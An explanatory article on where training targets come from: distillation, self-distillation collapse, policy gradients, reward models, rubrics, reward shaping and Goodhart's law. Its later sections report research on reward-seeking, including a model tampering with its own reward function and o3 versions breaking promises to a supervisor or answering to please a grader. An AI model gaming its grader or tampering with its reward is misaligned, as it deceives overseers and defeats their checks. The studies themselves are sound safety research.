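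No one specified a target for the push. It received its error signal the way a hidden unit does in backpropagation, and Reed and Marks point out that training hidden layers fits the same description.

The throw improves even though the forward model in this example is wrong by a factor of three, because the model correctly predicts that a harder push sends the ball further. If v were negative, each correction would make the throw worse. Vijayakumar notes in *Learning with Distal Teachers* that the controller can also learn from the predicted miss, t − ŷ, which doesn't require a throw. But if v stayed at 1, the controller would settle on a push of 2, which the model predicts will send the ball 2 metres but which actually sends it 6. Training therefore has to use real outcomes in either the controller's error or the forward model's.

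When several actions would hit the target, Vijayakumar adds a second loss term that penalises large actions. The designer then chooses both the effect and how to select among the actions that produce it.

### Another network's outputs

In distillation, a student network learns to match the outputs of a teacher network, which has usually finished training. For an image of a handwritten 3, a human label assigns a probability of 1 to the digit 3. A teacher might assign 0.9 to 3, 0.08 to 8 and the rest to the other digits. Cross-entropy is lowest when the student outputs the teacher's probabilities, which, unlike the label, indicate that this particular 3 looks a little like an 8.

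The teacher can also supply targets for unlabelled inputs. In the X-ray example, a teacher that has learned to rely on the lungs and ignore the marker outputs 0 for healthy lungs with a marker, and a student trained on that image can no longer rely on the marker. If the teacher relies on the marker instead, it outputs 1 for the same image, and the student learns the shortcut just as efficiently. The targets are therefore only as good as the teacher, and which features the teacher relies on depends on its training data and inductive bias.

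As long as the teacher's weights stay fixed, the student can't change the targets, so it can reduce its loss only by becoming more like the teacher.

### The network's own outputs

In self-distillation, the teacher is a version of the student. The designer makes two views of each input, for instance by cropping a photograph in two ways or changing its brightness, and trains the network to give both views the same output. The aim is for the output to depend on what the photograph shows and not on how it was taken.

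A network that gives the same output for every input satisfies this rule. The outputs for the two views always match, so the loss is zero even though the network has learned nothing. This failure is called representation collapse.

Suppose a linear unit has two inputs, brightness and shape, and two views of a picture have brightness 1 and 2 but the same shape. The outputs differ by w₁, the weight on brightness, so the loss is ½w₁². Training shrinks w₁ to zero and leaves w₂, the weight on shape, where it started. The unit now ignores brightness, as the designer wanted. If the views also differ in shape, by amounts that vary from picture to picture, both weights shrink to zero and every picture gets the same output. The views determine what the network discards, and no term in the loss makes it keep any information.

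*Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) reports a collapse of this kind in a large network. When the student was trained to match only one layer of the teacher, its loss fell steadily. But after about 1,000 passes through the data, its representations became much less useful for classifying images and varied along fewer and fewer independent dimensions. The teacher was a moving average of the student, so as the student's representations lost dimensions, the teacher's did too, which made matching easier. Training the student to match several layers prevented the collapse.

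Designers have several ways to prevent collapse, and they usually combine them.

- **A slow teacher.** After each step, the teacher's weights move a small part of the way towards the student's. No gradient passes into the teacher, so training can't directly change the target to fit the student. Blocking the gradient is not always enough. In the linear example, using each view in turn as the fixed target for the other gives exactly the same weight changes as before.
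- **An extra layer on the student's side.** *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026) describes this arrangement in BYOL, an early method, where a small additional network predicts the teacher's output from the student's. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) studies a related case that is simple enough to solve exactly. With a shared extra layer and a blocked gradient, there are solutions in which different classes stay apart.
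- **Sharpening and balancing.** These apply when the output is a set of probabilities over categories that the network defines for itself. Sharpening exaggerates the differences between the teacher's probabilities, so that it can't settle on giving every category the same one. Balancing spreads each batch of examples across the categories, so that they can't all end up in one.
- **A term for spread.** The designer can add a term to the loss that depends on how the outputs vary across examples. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) argues that a suitable term makes the slow teacher unnecessary.

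*Asymmetric Dual Self-Distillation for 3D Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2025) tested sharpening and balancing by removing them. Without either, the network gave all 4,096 categories equal probability whatever the input. With both, its outputs for single examples became more definite, while the examples as a whole stayed spread over many categories. The collapsed network had a high loss, about 8.3, because cross-entropy includes the entropy of the teacher's output. As *Panda* (2025) explains, the student already matches the teacher then, so the gradient is zero and training can't undo the collapse. If the network had instead collapsed by putting every example in one category, the loss would have been zero, so the size of the loss doesn't show whether a network has collapsed.

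Preventing a constant output doesn't guarantee a useful one. *dIon* (2026), which applies self-distillation to measurements of molecules, makes this point after describing how its designers had to tune the sharpening and the teacher's speed for stable training. For example, a network could spread photographs evenly over its categories according to the camera that took them.

Self-distillation is the hard case for the idea that a learner can supply its own targets. The other kinds of target in the table make a low loss harder to reach. A network that gave the same prediction after every word in Elman's stream could at best match the overall word frequencies, and would do worse than one that used the preceding words. In self-distillation, the target changes with the learner, so something else has to make a low loss hard to reach. The data provide some of this difficulty, because both views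 come from a real photograph, and the designer provides the rest by choosing the views and the safeguards. Training needs no labels, but researchers commonly use labelled examples to evaluate the result.

### Whether anyone specifies self-supervised targets

In self-supervised learning, the targets are parts of the data itself, though people also use the term for self-distillation. Supporters sometimes argue that self-supervised learning has no designer-specified target.

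1. In self-supervised learning, nobody writes down the target for each example.
2. If nobody wrote down the target for an example, then the designer did not specify it.

A designer can specify a target by giving a rule for finding it, without knowing its value. A manager who tells a clerk to copy the total from every invoice has specified what to copy without knowing any of the totals. In the same way, "the next word in this corpus" fixes every target in advance, although the designer may not have read the corpus. Reed and Marks write that in unsupervised learning the teacher is "in a sense, built into the system", because what the system finds depends on its design. Werbos, in *Supervised Learning*, defines supervised learning as any method that trains a network to approximate a function from inputs to targets, and calls it a "semantic error" to describe the same task as unsupervised. By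 that definition, next-word prediction is supervised learning.

The designer of a self-supervised system makes at least four choices that affect what the network learns. One is what to hide, as the comparison of next-token and masked prediction showed. Another is what the network must predict. In the experiment on matching hidden layers, the representations improved or decayed depending only on which layers were matched.

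The third choice is how to score the prediction. Elman used squared error, so the ideal output for each word was its probability of coming next. With absolute error, the ideal output would be the median, which is 0 for any word less than 50% likely, so the ideal network would output 0 for every word at most points in the stream.

The last choice is the corpus, and Elman used next-item prediction on several. One network learned to apply exclusive-or from a stream of bits in which every third bit was the exclusive-or of the previous two. Another was trained on a stream of letters without spaces. Its error rose at the start of each word and fell as the word went on, so it had picked up some information about where words begin. A third learned grammatical categories from the stream of words. The networks differed in size but used the same rule, and each learned the regularities of its own data.

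Elman's word corpus also shows how a person can create regularities that nobody labelled. His network grouped dragons, monsters and lions together because, in the sentences his program generated, they smash plates and eat people, while mice and cats do neither. If the program had let mice do everything dragons do, neither the word stream nor the arbitrary input codes would have distinguished the two.

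With real text, this influence is weaker. People who had no part in the training wrote the words, and no designer could read them all or list the regularities they contain, so the network can learn things that its designer doesn't know. The designer still specifies the rule as completely as in any other kind of training, so the claim that self-supervised learning has no designer-specified target is right only about the values.

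Selecting the training text and choosing the target values aren't always clearly separate. A designer who removes a website from the corpus writes no targets but changes the probability of every word the site used unusually often. The more narrowly designers select the text, the closer they come to choosing the values. At the extreme, a designer who writes the whole corpus, or the program that generates it, as Elman did, fixes the values too.

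## Reward as feedback that grades without correcting

The targets described so far, from a radiologist's label to the landing point of a ball, specify what an output or its effect should have been. A reward is a number that grades what a system did without specifying what it should have done. When the ball in the throwing example landed at 1.5 metres, the target of 2 metres showed that the push was too weak. A reward of 0 for a miss would have shown that the push was wrong, but not whether it was too weak or too strong. Likewise, if a network answers 8 for an image of a 3, the label gives an error signal for all ten output units, but a reward of 0 rules out only the 8 and leaves nine possible digits.

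In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Designers use this method when they can recognise a good result but can't write one down for every input, or when many different outputs would work equally well.

### The policy gradient

A policy gives the probability of each action in a given situation. A network usually outputs one number per action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: p_a = e^(z_a) / Σ_b e^(z_b), where z_a is the logit of action a and the sum runs over all actions b. The system then picks an action at random with these probabilities.

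Let r_a be the reward for action a. The expected reward is the sum of p_a r_a over all actions, and its slope with respect to the logit of an action k is

Σ_a p_a r_a ([a = k] − p_k)

where [a = k] is 1 if a is k and 0 otherwise. The factor p_a makes this sum an average over the actions that the policy itself takes. One try therefore gives an estimate of the slope that is right on average. After taking action a and receiving reward r, training changes every logit by

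Δz_k = η r ([a = k] − p_k)

This is the simplest policy-gradient update, known as REINFORCE. Suppose there are two actions, each with probability 0.5, and the chosen one earns a reward of 1. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, its logit rises by 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05 and the other logit falls by 0.05. The chosen action's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.525.

The bracketed term in the update is also the error signal that cross-entropy would give if the chosen action were the target. The network therefore takes a supervised step towards the action it chose, scaled by the reward. A reward of 0 produces no step, and a reward of −1 produces a step equal in size and opposite in direction to the step for a reward of 1.

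The reward enters only as a multiplier, so it doesn't have to be smooth. A count of mistakes has no usable gradient for a threshold unit, but the expected count under a random policy changes smoothly with the weights. Lecture slides from MIT give this smoothing as one reason for using random policies, and exploration as another. Exploration is essential because the system learns only from actions it has tried. If one action in a thousand earns a reward of 1, the rest earn 0, and all are equally likely to be chosen, it takes a thousand tries on average before any weight changes, whereas a labelled example would change the weights on the first try.

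Even a poor action becomes more likely when its reward is positive. Suppose a policy picks actions A and B equally often, and A gets a reward of 1 while B gets a reward of 3. When the policy picks A, the update still makes A more likely, even though B is better.

| Rewards used | Change in A's logit after picking A | Change in A's logit after picking B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | +0.05 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
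| −1 and 1 (2 subtracted from each) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The average is the same in both rows because ([a = k] − p_k) averages to zero over the policy's actions, so any constant multiplied by it also averages to zero. But in the second row, every step goes in the right direction. Designers therefore subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward.

### Delayed reward and the temporal-difference error

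In chess the reward comes at the end of the game. Crediting every move with the final result would discourage good moves in lost games, so designers usually also train the system to estimate the value of each state, which is the total reward it can expect from there on. A discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the system moves from a state with value 0.5 to one with value 0.8, the reward for the move is 0 and the discount is 0.9. The target for the first state's value is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The temporal-difference error is the target minus the old estimate, 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first state's value rises to 0.522. The update has the form of the delta rule, but it treats the target as fixed even though the target also depends on the weights.

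Here the reward was 0, so the whole target came from the learner's own estimate. If the next state's true value is only 0.3, the correct value of the first state is 0.27, and the update moved its estimate the wrong way. As in self-distillation, the target moves with the learner. The rewards keep the estimates from drifting into a shared error. If every state had the same estimated value c and no state gave a reward, each target would be 0.9c, and repeated updates would shrink the estimates to zero, the correct value.

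Information about a real reward travels backwards one state at a time. Suppose state A leads to state B, leaving B earns a reward of 1, both states' values start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5.

| Pass through the chain | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Eventually | 0.9 | 1 |

The temporal-difference error can also replace the reward in the policy update. In the first example, if the policy had given the move a probability of 0.5, its logit would rise by 0.1 × 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.011, although the move received no reward. An incorrect value estimate can therefore reinforce a wrong action. The critic in the CoinRun agents supplied such estimates, and it had learned to assign a higher value to the wall than to the coin.

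### Rewards learned from comparisons

No program can compute how good a letter of condolence is. People can judge one, but they tend to be more consistent when they compare two letters than when they mark each out of ten. A reward model is a network that learns from such comparisons to give every response a score, s. The usual method takes the probability that a person prefers response A to response B to be

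1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 73.1%. The cross-entropy loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313 if the person preferred A and 1.313 if they preferred B. When the person preferred A, the error signal raises A's score and lowers B's, each in proportion to 1 − 0.731 = 0.269.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes neither the predictions nor the loss. A score of zero therefore has no special meaning, and even a useless answer can have a positive score. If people compare only answers to the same prompt, the added constant can also differ between prompts. This does no harm in a policy update that uses a suitable baseline for each prompt.

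The gap between two reward scores reflects how many people prefer one output to the other, not how much better it is. If a share p of people prefer A to B, the ideal gap is log(p/(1 − p)). If 99% of people prefer a letter that spells the recipient's name correctly to an otherwise identical one that misspells it, the ideal gap is 4.60. If 60% prefer a moving letter to a conventional one and 40% find it excessive, the ideal gap is 0.41. A policy trained on these scores therefore gains about eleven times as much reward for correcting the name as for writing the moving letter instead of the conventional one.

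Some preferences don't fit any set of scores. If two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A, the best the model can do is score all three equally and predict 50% for each pair.

The designer freezes the trained reward model, lets the policy write responses and trains the policy on the scores the reward model gives them. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Training can push the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, so designers usually penalise the policy for moving far from its starting point.

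### Automatic checks and written rubrics

For some tasks, a program can grade the result. It can compare the final answer to a math problem with the known answer, run software against tests, or check a formal proof line by line. Researchers often call training on such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

An answer key provides a target only for the last few words of a solution, so training on it with cross-entropy would teach the network to write the answer but not the reasoning before it. With a reward, the network can generate its own reasoning and learn from the attempts that end correctly. But checking only the answer also rewards bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. For example, a network that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, so the update makes crossing out digits more likely.

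One common method has the network attempt each problem several times and uses the average reward as the baseline. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt counts as zero and the network learns nothing from that problem. Choosing problems of suitable difficulty therefore matters as much as designing the check.

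Rubrics extend grading to tasks that no program can check. A person or a model writes a list of criteria with points for each, and a language model judges which ones a response meets. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the warning sign of an emergency, 3 for asking about other medicines and 2 for plain language, and takes off 4 for recommending a dangerous dose. A response that earns all 10 points but recommends a dangerous dose scores 6, while one that omits only the warning sign scores 5. The weights therefore rank the response with the dangerous dose higher, which the designer may not have intended.

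A rubric can also reward a step because it usually helps. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. Asking about other medicines is meant to prevent a harmful combination, but the rubric rewards the question whether or not it prevents one.

Developers now combine these sources. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental model it described in January 2025, using only rules that checked the answer and its format. It avoided a reward model because it feared that the network would learn to exploit one. For R1, the finished model, it kept the rules for reasoning problems and added reward models for general requests. Moonshot AI used automatic checks where it could for Kimi K2, from July 2025, and had the model itself compare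 open-ended answers using written rubrics. The largest American companies publish few details about their own mixtures. By 2026 researchers often called any automated process that scores a model's outputs a grader.

Sending each prompt to one grader avoids having to weigh different rewards against each other. Adding rewards requires a weight, as any sum of losses does. With equal weights, a correct answer that gets 1 from the check and 0 from a reward model scores lower than a charming wrong answer that gets 0 and 1.5. A designer might instead count the reward model's score only when the answer passes the check, but then shifting all of the model's scores by a constant can change which answer gets the higher reward. If they were all 5 lower, the correct answer would get 1 − 5 = −4 and the wrong one 0, so the network would learn to fail the check.

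### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add rewards for partial progress so that learning doesn't depend on a rare final success. This is called reward shaping, and it can change which behaviour is best. Suppose an agent can move from state A to state B and then to a goal, where it earns a reward of 1. With a discount of 0.9 per step, going straight to the goal is worth 0.9 from A. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.9 for every move from A to B, going straight is worth 1.8. But moving back and forth between A and B for ever earns the bonus every second step, which is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

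In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified the bonuses that can't cause this. The designer assigns every state a number Φ (phi), its potential, and gives a move from state s to state s′ the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a sequence of moves, the discounted extra rewards are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each term cancels part of the one before, so the total is −Φ(s₀) plus a remainder that vanishes if the sequence goes on forever or ends in a state with potential 0. Every policy that starts from s₀ gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Conversely, if a bonus depends on the states and action but doesn't have this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which no best policy under the combined reward is best under the original one.

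In the example, let B have potential 1 and the other states 0. Moving from A to B now adds 0.9 to the reward, and moving back adds −1, or −0.9 after discounting. The loop earns nothing, and going straight to the goal is still worth 0.9.

The theorem concerns the best policy, which training may never reach. A badly chosen potential can slow learning or leave a half-trained network with a poor policy. When a language model gets a single grade for a whole response, the response counts as one action, and the end has potential 0, the only safe bonus is one that is the same for every response to a given prompt. If the designer cares only about the answer, a rubric point for showing one's working changes which response is best.

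### The reward hypothesis

Shaping starts from a reward that already expresses the designer's goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that such a reward always exists, because every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

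"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" treats a goal as a preference between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Because actions have uncertain results, the preference must also rank gambles between histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, at every history length beyond some point, the gamble it produces ranks at least as high. The paper proves that a reward and a discount, each depending only on the latest step, can represent the goal if and only if the goal meets five conditions.

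1. **Completeness.** For any two gambles, the goal prefers one or counts them as equal. Someone who thinks justice and mercy can't be compared has no such goal.
2. **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence.** If A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble with B in place of A.
4. **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
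5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same first step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a number γ(t) from 0 to 1.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if the first four conditions hold, every outcome can be given a utility so that the goal amounts to maximising expected utility. One could then define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings, but that change may depend on everything that happened before, so computing it may require a complete memory. The fifth condition removes this dependence by allowing the utility of a history to equal the reward for its first step plus γ(t) times the utility of the rest. When two histories begin with the same step, its reward cancels in the comparison, so the step can weaken a preference between what follows but can't reverse it.

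The fifth condition fails if the goal is to take different actions in two successive states, because the better second action depends on the first. It also fails if the goal penalizes variance strongly. Suppose the system first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, which is better if the goal subtracts more than 2 for each unit of variance. A rule that ignores the first reward can't do this. Both problems disappear if the system's state includes a record of the earlier step.

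Constraints are harder to accommodate. Suppose a taxi should save as much time as possible while staying within an energy budget on average. Option A saves 1 minute and exactly meets the budget. Option B saves 5 minutes but exceeds the budget by one unit, so A is better. Option C saves no time and uses one unit less than the budget. A half-and-half gamble between B and C meets the budget and saves 2.5 minutes on average, while the same gamble between A and C saves only 0.5. Mixing A and B with C therefore reverses their order, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which a constraint violates continuity. The rule that no amount of good advice makes up for any risk of a dangerous dose also violates continuity, so no finite penalty in a rubric expresses it exactly.

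People often behave in ways that break these conditions, but Bowling and colleagues reply that how people pursue goals is separate from whether they can state them rationally. The result also covers a designer who sets the reward for a separate system, and it proves that a reward exists if the designer can rank every gamble over everything that might happen. Few designers have such a ranking in mind, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

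### Whether a trained network pursues its reward

Even a perfect reward wouldn't guarantee that the network adopts it as a goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that it usually wouldn't. He defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. His main example is a robot trained by a person who presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin.

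1. In a policy-gradient method, reward acts by strengthening the computations that led to the rewarded action.
2. While the robot puts rubbish away, those computations mostly concern rubbish and bins, not the button.
3. Training therefore builds up habits and goals that concern rubbish.
4. A robot that later understands the button will also understand that pressing it would change its goals, and that less rubbish would then get put away.
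5. So it will probably not press the button for its own sake.

The first step follows from the update derived above, in which the reward only multiplies a change to the chosen action's logit. Turner adds that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies it, such as reaching the bin. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people don't mainly pursue it. He also argues that the theorems guaranteeing a reward-maximising policy don't apply, because they require the system to try every action often enough, which no real robot would do.

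*Two notions of a goal* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of "goal", the state that a system tries to bring about and the measure by which someone judges its success. Reward is clearly the success measure in reinforcement learning. The disagreement is about whether it is also the state that the trained network tries to bring about, and Turner denies that it usually is.

Critics reply that Turner's second step understates the effect of selection. Graders are imperfect, so doing whatever the grader rewards will sometimes earn more than doing the task, and gradient descent tends to favour policies that earn more. If the robot's trainer can't see behind the sofa, the robot is rewarded for hiding rubbish there too. Turner answers that a system is trained only on actions it has taken, and that a system that understands its training can avoid actions that would change its goals. This is plausible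 for a robot that must walk over to a button, but weaker for a language model, which can find a flaw in its grader by chance during millions of attempts.

Whether a system pursues reward also depends on its algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) cites an objection by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A system that simulates the results of its actions and picks the action with the highest predicted reward pursues predicted reward, because its designer built it to. Turner later limited his essay to methods without such planning.

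Language models also learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins, because their training text discusses it. In December 2025, Turner withdrew his assumption that thoughts about reward would come too late to become a main goal. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than before, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one by itself. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which the company's model Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

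*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the question into a small mathematical model. A network reasons about its reward on a share p of its attempts and otherwise relies on task-specific skills. If the two approaches earn S and L on average, the expected reward is pS + (1 − p)L, and its slope with respect to the logit of p is p(1 − p)(S − L). With p = 0.01, S = 0.9 and L = 0.5, this slope is about 0.004, while the slope for improving the specific skill is about 0.25 if that skill is also measured by a logit. In one environment, the skill therefore improves long before reasoning about reward becomes common. But if reasoning about reward carries over fully between a hundred such environments and the specific skills don't carry over at all, the slopes for reasoning about reward add up to about 0.4, and it can spread first. The model treats every attempt as one approach or the other, and nobody has yet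 checked it against real training. Testing it would require measuring how much better reasoning about reward performs and how well it transfers.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker behaves like a model that shares the designer's aims whenever the grader rewards what the designer wants, so they set the grader's rewards and the designer's wishes in conflict. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two goals. They used training rather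 than a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve claims in a prompt or recognise a test.

The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
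|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 coding tests, where the documents were about harmless matters of style, the tendency to follow the grader also rose on average over the run, though the amount varied by test. The tendency to follow other authorities, including a fictional EU regulation, changed little.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) also tested the method on models whose leanings they already knew. They trained one copy of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the authority each copy was trained to please. A version that another group had trained to cheat on tests had a gap of 86 points in the grader's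 favour, compared with 33 for the original model.

These results count against the view that reward only shapes habits, since the late version adjusts its behaviour to a belief about the grader that it acquired after the run. They don't show that o3 is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish a task still finishes the task, and the method can't determine whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. One published transcript is closer to Turner's definition. A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues selected that transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

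## Training on a proxy for what the designer wants

The rewards in the last section all stand in for something harder to measure. An answer key stands in for sound reasoning, and a reward model's score stands in for what people would think of a letter. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that the designer trains on in place of the intended objective. It can supply the targets in supervised training as well as the reward in reinforcement learning.

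| | Training uses | The designer wants | Why the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy objective | A patient's medical costs | The patient's need for care | Even perfect cost records measure something else |
| Surrogate loss | Logistic loss | Few mistakes | The designer can count mistakes, but the count has no usable gradient |
| Noisy label | One radiologist's reading of an X-ray | Whether the patient has pneumonia | The radiologist looks for the right thing but sometimes misses it |
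| Misspecified reward | A bonus for every second a robot takes to reach a door, typed by mistake instead of a penalty | A fast robot | The reward ranks slow robots above fast ones |

A misspecified reward need not involve a proxy. The robot's designer could measure exactly what mattered but made a typing error. A proxy can also be harmless. For example, the height of the mercury in a thermometer is a proxy for temperature, but the two always rise together, so training a heating system on either works equally well.

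Designers use proxies because the intended objective is slow, costly or impossible to measure. It takes years to learn whether career advice was good, so a designer can train on users' thumbs-up clicks instead. Hospital bills can stand in for patients' need for care because hospitals already have them, whereas a panel of doctors would have to judge every patient. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the example of institutions counting citations because no one has a formula for being a good scientist.

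### Cost in place of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future medical costs, and patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. It did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients.

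At the automatic cutoff, however, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. The gap arose because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly due to Black patients' poorer access to care. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they and the manufacturer trained the program on a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%.

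The training worked correctly. If two patients are equally ill and one will cost $8,000 and the other $6,000, a perfect predictor of cost ranks the first higher. More data or a larger network would only bring the predictions closer to this ranking. The usual check, accuracy on held-out patients, could not reveal the problem because it also compared predictions with costs.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that cause this, which often occur together.

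The mildest problem with training on a proxy is selection on noise. An inexact proxy is too high for some cases and too low for others, so the cases with the highest scores are mostly ones for which it is too high. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the one such problem that nobody can avoid.

In the second mechanism, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at extreme values. If people compared answers of 50 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer one, a reward model may learn that longer is better, and a policy trained on it may write 3,000-word answers.

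Causal confusion can also cause problems within the ordinary range. Suppose longer answers are better only because well-informed writers have more to say. Padding a 100-word answer to 200 words then raises the score without adding information.

The last mechanism is deliberate gaming, in which someone with other aims learns what the measure is and arranges to score well. In one story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect the reward. A capable AI system could also game its measure, and the next section covers systems that exploit their graders.

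In the health-care case, cost depended on access to care as well as on need. Manheim and Garrabrant would class this as a worse form of selection on noise, because the proxy has a cause that the goal doesn't share. But this "noise" was correlated with race, so averaging over more patients could not remove it.

### Selecting on noise, worked through

Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. A case scores 4. The true value and the noise add up to 4, and nothing distinguishes one from the other statistically, so each has an expected value of 2. In general, the expected true value is the score times

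Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise))

If the noise had three times the variance of the true value, a score of 4 would mean an expected true value of 1.

On average, therefore, only half of any gain in the score is a gain in true value. A case that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5, so it is still the best choice. If noise of this kind were the only problem, more selection would always raise the expected true value, though by less than it raises the score.

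This changes when the noise has heavy tails, which means that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. The table compares normal noise with heavy-tailed noise of the same variance. The true value is normal with a variance of 1 in both cases. (The heavy-tailed noise follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to a variance of 1.)

| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal noise | Expected true value, heavy-tailed noise |
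|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |

Up to a score of about 3, the two kinds of noise are hard to tell apart. Above that, a higher score under heavy-tailed noise suggests a lower true value. A score of 10 almost always comes from a single rare, large error, because a true value near 10 is far less likely.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, when the noise is independent of the true value, the effect of raising the cutoff on the score depends on the tails of the noise. If they are sufficiently heavier than those of the true value, raising the cutoff eventually brings the expected true value back to the average without selection. If they are light enough and the true value has no upper bound, the expected true value rises without limit.

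El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further selection on the proxy is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They estimate that for heavy-tailed noise, selection risks doing harm once the selected fraction falls to about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ (rho) is the correlation between proxy and aim. For a correlation of 0.9, this is 48%, so picking even the top quarter could be counterproductive. Picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are rough, but they show that a proxy can correlate highly with the aim across all cases and still be a poor guide to the few that score highest.

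### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising harder against a learned proxy. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of humans. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

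They optimised against the proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. For best-of-n, this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

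R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

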